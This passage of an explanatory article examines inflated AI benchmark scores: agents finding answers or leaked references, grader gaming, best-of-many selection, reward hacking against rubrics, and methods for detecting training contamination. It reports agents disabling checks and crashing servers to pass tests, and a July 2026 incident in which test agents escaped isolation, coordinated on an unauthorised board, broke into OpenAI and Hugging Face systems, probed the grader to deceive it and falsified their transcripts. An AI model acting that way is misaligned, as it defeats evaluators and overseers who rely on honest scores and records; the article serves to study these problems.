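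The largest score inflation Wang and colleagues report is 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That seems too high, because they detected the actual answer on only 3 of those questions, which could add at most 2 points to the agent's score. The 4% matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all the questions (24.8%) and its accuracy on those where no benchmark site appeared (20.8%), but the two sets may differ in difficulty.

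### Finding the survey that serves as the reference

Research agents can also find a reference text when the task has no single correct answer. *SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 systems to write literature surveys on 100 topics and compared each result with a published survey on the same topic. An agent that finds the published survey can borrow its structure, arguments and list of sources.

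To check for leakage, software searched all 1,062 generated surveys for the title of the matching human-written survey. People then read the flagged surveys and counted only those that relied on the human-written one for a substantial part of their content. They confirmed leakage in 1% of surveys from plain language models, 7% of those from specialised survey-writing systems and 47% of those from research agents. Most of the research agents' cases came from Gemini Deep Research, with leakage in 85 of its 99 surveys, compared with 8 of 98 for Qwen Deep Research.

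Guo and colleagues then recomputed the scores without the leaked surveys from research agents. The matching score in the table pairs each part of a generated survey with at most one part of the human-written survey and penalises repetition. The closeness score measures how closely each part resembles the most similar part of any human-written survey in the test.

| Surveys | Number | Matching score | Closeness score |
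|---|---|---|---|
| Research agents, all | 197 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Research agents, without leaked surveys | 104 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Plain language models | 200 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Specialised systems | 665 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The research agents kept their narrow lead on the matching score, and their closeness score rose. Guo and colleagues conclude that leakage doesn't explain the agents' lead over the specialised systems.

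However, removing the leaked surveys also changed the mix of agents in the average. Of the 104 surveys that remained, 90 came from Qwen and 14 from Gemini. If each survey counts equally, the second row mostly reflects Qwen's performance, and we can't tell from it how much Gemini gained from finding the references. A better test would have Gemini write about the same topics again with the human-written surveys blocked. The audit could also miss surveys that paraphrased the reference without naming it.

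### Obtaining answers or tampering with the grader

Angulo and colleagues distinguish acquired contamination from grader gaming. In acquired contamination, an action changes the information the system has about the answer, as when a student finds the answer key. In grader gaming, an action changes what the scorer does with an answer that is already fixed, as when a student changes the marks. Hiding the answers won't prevent grader gaming.

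Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report how often each occurred in CAISI's logs.

| Test | What agents did | Type | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Obtaining answers | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | Obtaining answers | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
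| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The logs were too numerous for people to read, so CAISI used language models to search them, as CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains. Several models read each log together with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that test. Each model rated its confidence in any cheating it found from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People checked every successful case, but nobody checked all the logs for missed ones, so the percentages are lower bounds.

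These percentages are also averages over several models, which hides differences between them. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 tasks. The 0.1% is two cases, both from o3, or 0.4% of that model's attempts. The 0.2% is five cases, all from o4-mini, or 1% of its attempts. On Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3 found answers online, and GPT-5 did so more often. These two were among the more capable models in the review, so its low averages offer little reassurance about the stronger agents released since.

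CAISI counts behavior as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, whatever the model intended. On SWE-bench Verified, agents had internet access so that they could install the software they needed. An agent that installed the latest version of a library and read the repaired code was cheating by this definition, even if no instruction forbade it.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents attack software to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents ran with reduced safeguards on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. They got around this isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents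 had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The published accounts differ on the agents' main motive. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an evaluation organisation, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked.

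Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board. But the agents expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended method, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of other test runs on Hugging Face.

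OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published a month after the first statement, supports parts of both accounts. It describes attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause of the incident, but also reports that most agents already had the correct flag and that, in many cases, their reasoning about the grader kept the attack going. The explanation by Wijk and colleagues fits the latter finding better, since agents that already had the answer had little reason to steal it. The accounts may disagree partly over the word "solution", which can mean either the flag or a legitimate way of getting it.

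The attack also did not raise the agents' scores, according to OpenAI, whose version of the grader checked only the flag, not the method used to get it. But that grader would have accepted a flag obtained by cheating, so the agents' earlier shortcut could have inflated their scores.

The incident also exposed a weakness in checking transcripts, because agents experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Angulo and colleagues therefore argue that an agent's transcript can't prove that the agent stayed isolated. They also caution that a single incident under relaxed safeguards shows such a breach is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

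### When is looking something up a legitimate skill?

Doctors, programmers and researchers often look things up, and an agent that does this well is more useful. In Han and colleagues' experiment, blocking Hugging Face lowered the agents' scores on Humanity's Last Exam far less than turning off search altogether did. Much of the benefit of search may therefore be legitimate, although other websites could also have supplied leaked answers.

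Looking something up counts as leakage when it helps only because the question comes from a test. A doctor with a new patient can consult a treatment guideline, but no website lists that patient's case with the correct diagnosis. When a test is meant to show that an agent can answer medical questions using the web, reading the guideline is part of the ability being tested, but finding the test question with its answer is not. Even the guideline gives an unfair advantage if the test is meant to show that the underlying model can reason about medicine without help.

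The same applies to software. CAISI points out that a programmer fixing a bug in the real world can't copy a repair that nobody has written yet. Reading the later fix is therefore leakage if the score is supposed to show that an agent can solve new bugs. But someone who has to keep using an old version of a program may well be able to copy the repair from a newer one. If the score is supposed to show that an agent can get old software working, finding that repair is a good way to do the job and isn't leakage.

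Some cases are harder to classify. Valyu, which had no leaks on MedQA, had a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the medical database PubMed. Valyu seems to search such databases instead of the general web. A good literature search should find the article behind a question, but the article's conclusion may reveal the answer to a question meant to test how well a system interprets evidence. Similarly, anyone writing a new survey should find and cite earlier ones, but this becomes a problem in SurveyLens because surveys score higher when they resemble one of them.

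Han and colleagues argue that benchmarks like Humanity's Last Exam were never designed to measure search, and recommend tests built for that purpose. Cutting off access to the web and to a program's history makes a coding test less realistic, because programmers use both in their work. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, blocks both when it runs tests based on public code. It prefers tests based on private code, where agents can keep their usual tools without finding the answer.

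## How does leakage differ from Goodhart's law and from overfitting to a leaderboard?

Testing a coding agent on private code keeps it from finding the answers, but its score can still be too high because leakage is only one cause of inflated scores. Developers can also test many versions of a system and report only the highest score, which is partly luck, or train a system to score well on a metric that sometimes rewards bad output.

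### Three ways to inflate the same score

Suppose a program translates menus and really gets 60% of dishes right. Its developer tests it on 400 dishes, and an automatic grader marks each translation right or wrong. The figures in this example are invented.

If professional translations of 80 of the dishes leaked into the training data, the program may reproduce them. If it does, it gets all 80 right and 60% of the other 320, for a score of 68%.

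Even without leakage, the developer can train 20 equally good versions, test them all and report the best score. The versions' scores vary by chance around 60%, and the highest is about 65% on average.

In both cases the grader makes no mistakes. Now suppose it checks the main ingredient but not the cooking method. The developer trains a single version to pass the grader's checks, using only other menus. The program gets better at translating ingredients but worse at telling grilled from fried. The grader passes 75% of its translations, although only 58% are right.

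| Cause of the high score | Reported score | Same grader, new dishes | Human translator, new dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked translations | 68% | 60% | 60% |
| Best of 20 versions | 65% | 60% | 60% |
| Training on the grader | 75% | 75% | 58% |

Testing on new dishes reveals the leak and the lucky pick, because both gains depend on these particular 400 dishes. Detecting the training on the grader takes a better grader, not just new dishes. Knowing how many versions the developer tried helps separate a leak from luck. For example, the best of 20 equally good versions would reach 68% only about once in 100 attempts.

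Leakage, Goodhart's law and overfitting to a leaderboard overlap. Every reported score reveals a little about the test, so repeatedly selecting systems by their scores gradually leaks information about it, and training on a metric teaches a system what scores well. They are still worth separating because they need different remedies.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Later writers have used Goodhart's law so loosely that its meaning is unclear, according to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The paper applies the law to cases where optimization breaks the relationship between a goal and a proxy, the measurable stand-in for that goal. It distinguishes four variants, which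 often occur together.

| Variant | What breaks the relationship | Example from evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | The highest-scoring of 20 equally good translations is the one the metric overrates most |
| Extremal | High scores lie outside the range in which the metric worked | Longer answers are usually better, so a judge learns to reward length and then prefers ten pages to one |
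| Causal | Someone changes the score by a route that bypasses the goal | Practice with multiple-choice questions raises a knowledge score without adding knowledge |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the metric | Contestants who want prize money build an image generator that memorises photographs and evades the copying penalty |

The regressional variant has a simple formula. If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow normal distributions, then

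expected quality = average + (score − average) · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

where the error averages zero. If quality and error vary equally, a system that scores 10 points above average is probably only 5 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, since no usable metric is exact. It is also fairly mild, because the highest scorer is still the best bet.

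Errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous do more harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme differences in quality, a higher score goes with lower quality among the very highest scores. A metric that occasionally gives nonsense a huge score could behave like this once someone searches through enough outputs.

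Leakage can happen without a flawed metric or anyone trying to raise the score. A web crawl can collect a test by accident, and a model trained on that crawl will score too high even if the grader is perfect. Some writers treat overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a limited set of items as the proxy and general performance as the goal. Under that definition, reporting the best of 20 versions is the regressional variant. The definition is consistent, but it groups together problems that need different fixes. A longer test reduces the luck in a score but doesn't fix a grader that ignores cooking methods.

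### How much does picking the best of many add?

Suppose that k systems all have true accuracy p and take a test of n questions. Each score has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). On average, the best score exceeds p by cₖ standard errors, where cₖ is the expected largest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. This value is about 0.56 for 2 systems, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If p is 60%, the best score is too high by the following average number of points.

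| Systems tried | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 12.3 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 15.9 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of tries, and making the test 100 times as long cuts it to a tenth. The table's figures are for systems whose errors are independent, but real systems tend to fail on the same questions. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

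Developers can inflate their scores further by using each score to design the next submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote, which adds up their small advantages over chance. With 400 sets of guesses on 4,000 hidden answers, the best single set would score about 52%, while the vote would score about 57% on those answers and 50% on any other questions.

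### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Kaggle, the data-science competition site, limits how often entrants can submit and ranks them at the end on a separate private set. Those measures protect the final ranking better than the public one. Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, changes what the public leaderboard reveals:

1. The organiser scores each new submission without showing the result.
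2. If it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded.
3. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the previous best.

If the Ladder's margin is one point and the previous best is 70%, a submission that scores 70.4% gets the reply "70%", and so does one that scores 40%, so the entrant learns almost nothing from small fluctuations. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack's inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

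Blum and Hardt also wrote a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, at about one standard error of the difference between two submissions. They replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle photo-quality contest through it, and the ranking hardly changed. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. It is weaker evidence of how well the Ladder prevents overfitting, because little had occurred in that contest.

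*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found an attack that defeats the Ladder when the test set is small, and proposed reporting an estimate from a random resample of the test data instead of the exact score. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) added randomness to the Ladder itself and proved a tighter limit on its error.

The reusable holdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, allows a wider range of questions. An analyst can ask for any average over the data, such as a model's accuracy, and a program computes it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as one point, the program returns the training figure, which the analyst could have computed alone. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with random noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. The program also adds noise to the threshold,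 and it returns no more figures once the budget runs out.

The analyst therefore uses up the budget mainly by overfitting. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted questions stays below roughly the square of that size. Both methods assume that developers learn about the test data only through the scoring program, so neither will correct the score of a model that has trained on the test items.

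### Has repeated selection distorted real rankings?

Researchers had been reusing the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for about a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new ones by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. If overfitting from years of selection had inflated the old scores, the later gains should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, by an even larger margin.

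*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final results in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and similarly found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Blum and Hardt had suggested that the inflation stays small because developers who only check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best behave as if they were using the Ladder. Large test sets and errors shared across models also limit it. None of this protects a small test, or one where a developer can try many versions in private.

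*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raised that concern about Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people vote between answers from two anonymous models. It reported that a few companies could test many private versions and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The best of 27 equally good versions would score about two standard errors too high. With an invented standard error of 6 rating points, the score would be about 12 points too high, which could change the order of closely ranked models.

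The site's operators objected that real versions differ in quality, so the highest scorer wins partly because it is better. Both arguments fit the regressional formula. The winner's lead is part quality and part luck, in proportions that depend on how much the versions differ in quality. New votes after release would gradually correct for the luck.

The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, and found that training on such data could more than double a model's win rate on similar prompts. That advantage would persist with new votes, because the model has learned what this site's users ask and prefer. It counts as inflation only if the rating is meant to measure something broader than performance on this site.

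### Optimizing a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimize heavily for an imperfect metric. Their metric was a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its judgments, then optimized a language model's answers for the proxy's score.

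At first both scores rose. Then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. When the researchers simply chose the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual output (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), returns to its starting value at d = α/β and then drops below it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The researchers settled on the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, they fitted a similar curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

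The simple regressional variant, in which optimization favors lucky errors, can't explain the decline, because the gold score should still rise with the proxy, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant, in which optimization produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies and more training data made the problem less severe. Since the gold standard was itself a model, the curves don't measure how much people would have disliked the answers.

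### Training against rubrics

More recent work finds the same pattern when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the model's reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and others used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers but played no part in training. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel models.

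| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weaker judge often gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, or that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. The stronger judge made these kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

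The rubrics were flawed too, so a better judge solved only part of the problem. On medical questions, panel members using the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% checked correctness or penalised unwanted content.

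The panel consists of language models, which may share blind spots or mark down long answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this uncertainty in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by deliberately adding a flaw to the scoring. They added a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. In six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. It generally exploited features sooner if they already tended to occur in good answers.

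Training without a bonus raised the model's score on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Only the bonus differed between the two runs, so this is stronger evidence that a flaw in the judge can cause the damage.

### Does rubric dropout help?

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubric flaws harder to exploit by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time. They scored all answers to the same question in a given step on the same criteria, so the rewards remained comparable.

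GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, regraded answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 points. The next table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models.

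| Questions | Dropout | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About half the criteria | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half the criteria | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline. On science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the medical run at its peak would have worked about as well as dropout, but a developer would have needed the stronger judge to know when to stop. The developer would then have used that judge to select the model, so the judge's score would no longer be an independent check.

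The smaller gains may be luck, because most conditions had only one run. With a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, one run with half the criteria dropped averaged 26.2% and a repeat averaged 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout. The 7-point gain on science questions is harder to attribute to luck. Dropping similarly worded criteria together improved the reported results further, because a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion could no longer reward the same trick.

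Developers can also repair the rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another revises the rubric to catch it. For example, an answer could meet a rubric by naming Paris as the capital of France, even if it also places Paris in Asia. After up to seven rounds, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Models trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method can only fix flaws that the attacking model finds and a second model recognises as serious.

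### Why a secret reference set is not enough

| Remedy | Leaked answers | Repeated selection | Optimization against a flawed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret references | Prevents most leaks | No effect if developers still see scores | No effect |
| New test items | Removes the gain | Removes the gain | No effect |
| The Ladder or a reusable holdout | No effect | Limits the gain | No effect |
| A stronger judge or repaired rubric | No effect | No effect | Reduces the gain |
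| Rubric dropout | No effect | No effect | Slows the damage |

Keeping the references secret doesn't stop optimization from exploiting a metric's flaws, because those flaws usually don't depend on the particular references. In the notation M(x, h(x), r), a developer who can't see r can write other references for other inputs and run the same metric on them. If the menu grader ignores cooking methods on those dishes, it will ignore them on the secret ones too. Keeping the metric secret as well would help more, but a developer may train on a similar metric with the same weakness, as happens with COMET and BLEURT.

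The rubric dropout experiment shows this. Its 1,000 medical test questions did not appear in the training data, and doctors had written separate criteria for them, which the model could not access. Yet the scores GPT-4o-mini gave the model on these questions kept rising after Sonnet's scores for it had begun to fall. The model had learned habits that GPT-4o-mini overrated, and those habits worked just as well on questions the model had never seen.

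## How can leakage into training be detected?

Memorised answers raise scores only on the items that leaked, whereas optimizing against a flawed grader raises scores on any questions. A model trained on leaked items may therefore behave differently on them than on new ones, and investigators can look for that difference. Their method depends on how much access they have. When an agent instead finds answers during the test itself, the evidence is in its logs.

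| Access | Method | Sign of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text search | Training text matches a test item |
| Token probabilities | Min-K% Prob | Even a text's least likely words have fairly high probabilities |
| Token probabilities | Ordering test | The published order of the items is more probable than shuffled orders |
| Internal activations | Probe | A classifier can tell test items from comparable new ones |
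| Outputs only | Score comparison | The score drops on new or altered items |
| Outputs only | Context test | Related text makes the model's next-word guesses worse |

### Searching the training data

The usual search looks for n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words, that appear in both the test and the training data. Suppose a test includes this invented problem: "A café sells 12 squid sandwiches a day at 9 euros each. How much does it earn in a week?" Its 20 words contain 16 five-word sequences, and a web page that quotes the problem matches all of them. Another page might say: "Every day, a café sells a dozen squid sandwiches for 9 euros apiece. What are its weekly earnings?" This version matches none of the sequences, so the search misses it, although the answer is still 756 euros. The search can also flag harmless text, such as an unrelated problem that ends with the same question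 and therefore matches four sequences.

*IronLLM* (2026), which describes small language models for robots, uses a more careful version of phrase matching. Rare phrases count for more than common ones, and the search considers overlap with both the question and the answer. For the fine-tuning data, the developers also compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and are usually similar for paraphrases. They counted a match only if it had the same meaning as the test item and tested the same thing. But they describe the embedding search only for the fine-tuning data, so paraphrases in the pretraining data could have gone unnoticed.

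Comparing text detects leakage more reliably than comparing item identifiers. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether a translation of a word problem into formal logic is equivalent to a reference version. They tested it on 950 translations of 197 problems, and none of the problems' identifiers appeared in the training data. When they compared the wording, they found 34 problem statements that appeared in both the training and test data under different identifiers. Of the 950 test translations, 298 were of these problems, and 44 of those were also identical to a translation in the training data.

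To check how much the overlap mattered, the researchers then measured the model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct translation above a random incorrect one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.961 on all the translations and 0.955 on the 652 whose problem text was new. The difference of 0.006 was too small to change the model's lead over other methods. The shared problems may have been easier or harder than the rest, so the difference can't be attributed to exposure alone. The search would also have missed paraphrased problems.

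### Min-K% Prob

Outsiders rarely have the training data, but some can see the probability that a model gives each token of a text. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) tested a detector called Min-K% Prob. It assumes that an unfamiliar text will contain a few words that the model considers very unlikely, while a text from the training data will contain fewer. The detector takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

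Min-K%(x) = (1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers only those N tokens. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data.

Suppose a text has ten tokens and k is 20, so only two tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, the score is −1.96. If they are 0.001 and 0.01, it is −5.76. The investigator sets a threshold somewhere between such values. (*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which used the method to check that its own test material was new to the models, prints this rule the wrong way round.)

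Some texts are predictable even to a model that has never seen them. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the detector Min-K% Prob tends to classify unseen text made of common words as training data. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) compared detectors on five open models. Min-K% Prob averaged 56 to 62 on original texts of different lengths and 53 to 58 on paraphrases. A score of 50 is presumably chance.

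### Detectors that recognise dates and topics

Min-K% Prob was tested on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia articles about events. Articles from before a cutoff date count as training data and later ones as unseen. Newer detectors are still tested on it, and *Gap-K%* (2026) reports results for its detector on both WikiMIA and a second benchmark.

The older and newer articles in WikiMIA cover different events. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart without querying the model under investigation, and it was right about 86% of the time. A detector can therefore do well on WikiMIA by picking up a text's date or topic, even if it can't detect memorisation.

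A fairer test uses seen and unseen texts from the same sources. Braun describes an earlier study of Pythia, a family of models trained on a public collection called the Pile, part of which the developers held out. Detectors based on token probabilities barely beat chance at telling the training texts from the held-out ones. The proposed explanation was that the models saw most texts only about once and that many held-out texts closely resemble training texts. In another study, researchers tried the detectors on models deliberately trained on one copy of one benchmark and two copies of another. Min-K% Prob had AUCs of 0.475 and 0.496, no better than guessing.

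### The ordering test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid the need for unseen texts by comparing a benchmark with shuffled copies of itself. The order of the items in most benchmarks is arbitrary, so a model that never trained on the file should have no preference for the published order. A model that did train on it may have memorised that order. The simplest version of the test has three steps:

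1. The investigator joins the items in their published order and computes the log-probability of the whole text.
2. The investigator does the same for m random orders.
3. If c of the random orders are more probable than the published one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(m + 1).

The published order can take any of 100 ranks against 99 random orders. For a model that never trained on the file, the published order is just another random order, so each rank is equally likely. It comes first 1% of the time and in the top five 5% of the time, so an investigator who reports contamination only when p is at most 0.05 will wrongly report it for at most 5% of clean models. The dates, topics and difficulty of the items can't distort the result, because every comparison uses the same items.

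With m shuffles, this version can't produce a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would take a very large number of shuffles. The researchers therefore also ran a second version, in which they divided the file into blocks and measured how far the log-probability of each block's published order exceeded the average for its shuffled orders. They then used a t-test across the blocks to check whether the mean excess was above zero. The second version's false-positive guarantee is approximate.

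Oren and colleagues measured how much contamination the test can detect by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, including ten test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 items. The test missed all three sets that appeared only once. For the seven that appeared at least 10 times, the p-values were below one in ten billion. In further experiments, the threshold for detection was about four copies.

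They also audited four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a science test called ARC-Easy. The researchers consider this borderline because they ran so many tests. In 31 independent tests of clean models, the chance of getting at least one p-value that low is about 3%.

The guarantee fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. If a file numbers its items or groups similar questions together, a model that never trained on it could still assign a higher probability to the original order than to a shuffled one. The researchers checked for this by running the test on models that could not have trained on the benchmarks. They excluded 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, because the test flagged them even for these models.

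Testing a second model can help rule out file order as the cause of a positive result. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports that the test flagged four multilingual datasets for instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, but did not flag contamination for the untuned Gemma model. If file order had caused the result, we would expect the untuned model to prefer that order too. It is therefore plausible that Gemma was exposed to the datasets during instruction tuning.

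The ordering test looks for a memorised file, so it can miss paraphrased items or items that reached the training data separately. Other detectors have gaps too. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) evaluated detection methods on 25 open models, most of them instruction-tuned, and found that the methods solved only 201 of 335 detection challenges (60%). They did worse on specialised datasets used late in training.

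### Probing a model's internal activations

Memorisation might leave a trace inside a model that its output probabilities don't show. To look for one, an investigator can record the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate test items from new ones. But a probe will use any difference between the two groups, including their dates and topics.

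Braun designed a protocol to control for such differences, which requires new items that a classifier without access to the model can't tell from the test items. The probe uses activations recorded before the answer appears, because later ones could reveal whether the model can solve the question, and contamination would change that. The next steps are to measure how the probe's accuracy varies from layer to layer and to subtract the pattern found when a probe separates two groups of unseen items. Finally, the labels are reshuffled many times to estimate how large a result chance would produce.

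The strongest trial used the 1.4-billion-parameter models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. These models had trained on 7 or 50 copies of randomly chosen items from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The remaining PIQA items were used for comparison. Braun ran four experiments, varying the number of copies and how much of each item the probe could use.

One experiment gave a p-value of 0.0075, but with 7 copies rather than 50, although memorisation should produce a stronger signal with more copies. The subtracted pattern also depended heavily on how Braun had divided the unseen items. After he accounted for this, the p-value rose to 0.0745 and none of the four results was significant. The ordering test gave a p-value of practically zero for 50 copies of PIQA, so the probe missed heavy contamination that another method could detect. Braun leaves open whether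 activations contain a usable trace of exposure.

### Comparing scores on original and new items

An investigator who can see only a model's text output can still compare its scores on different questions. *ConStat* (2024) defines contamination by its effect on performance and looks for scores that are too high given the model's scores on reference benchmarks. It distinguishes between gains that depend on the exact wording of the questions, on the particular questions, and on the benchmark as a whole.

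These scores are invented. The second column of scores comes from models of similar ability and shows whether one set of questions is harder than another.

| Questions | Suspect model | Similar models | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Original, reworded | 78% | 65% | 13 points |
| New, of the same kind | 66% | 62% | 4 points |
| Another benchmark of the same ability | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

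Of the 15-point lead, 2 points depend on the wording, 9 on the particular items, and 4 on the style of the benchmark. The last 4 could come from ordinary practice with the format. ConStat's analysis of real models found very high levels of contamination in Mistral 7B and Yi 34B, and high levels in Llama 3 70B.

GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new school mathematics problems, allows a similar comparison with GSM8K. According to Braun's summary, its creators matched the two sets on how many people could solve the problems, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading ones dropped little or not at all. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K problems tended to drop more, which supports memorisation as part of the explanation. Braun cautions that a drop could also come from an unmatched difference in difficulty or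 from habits suited to GSM8K's style.

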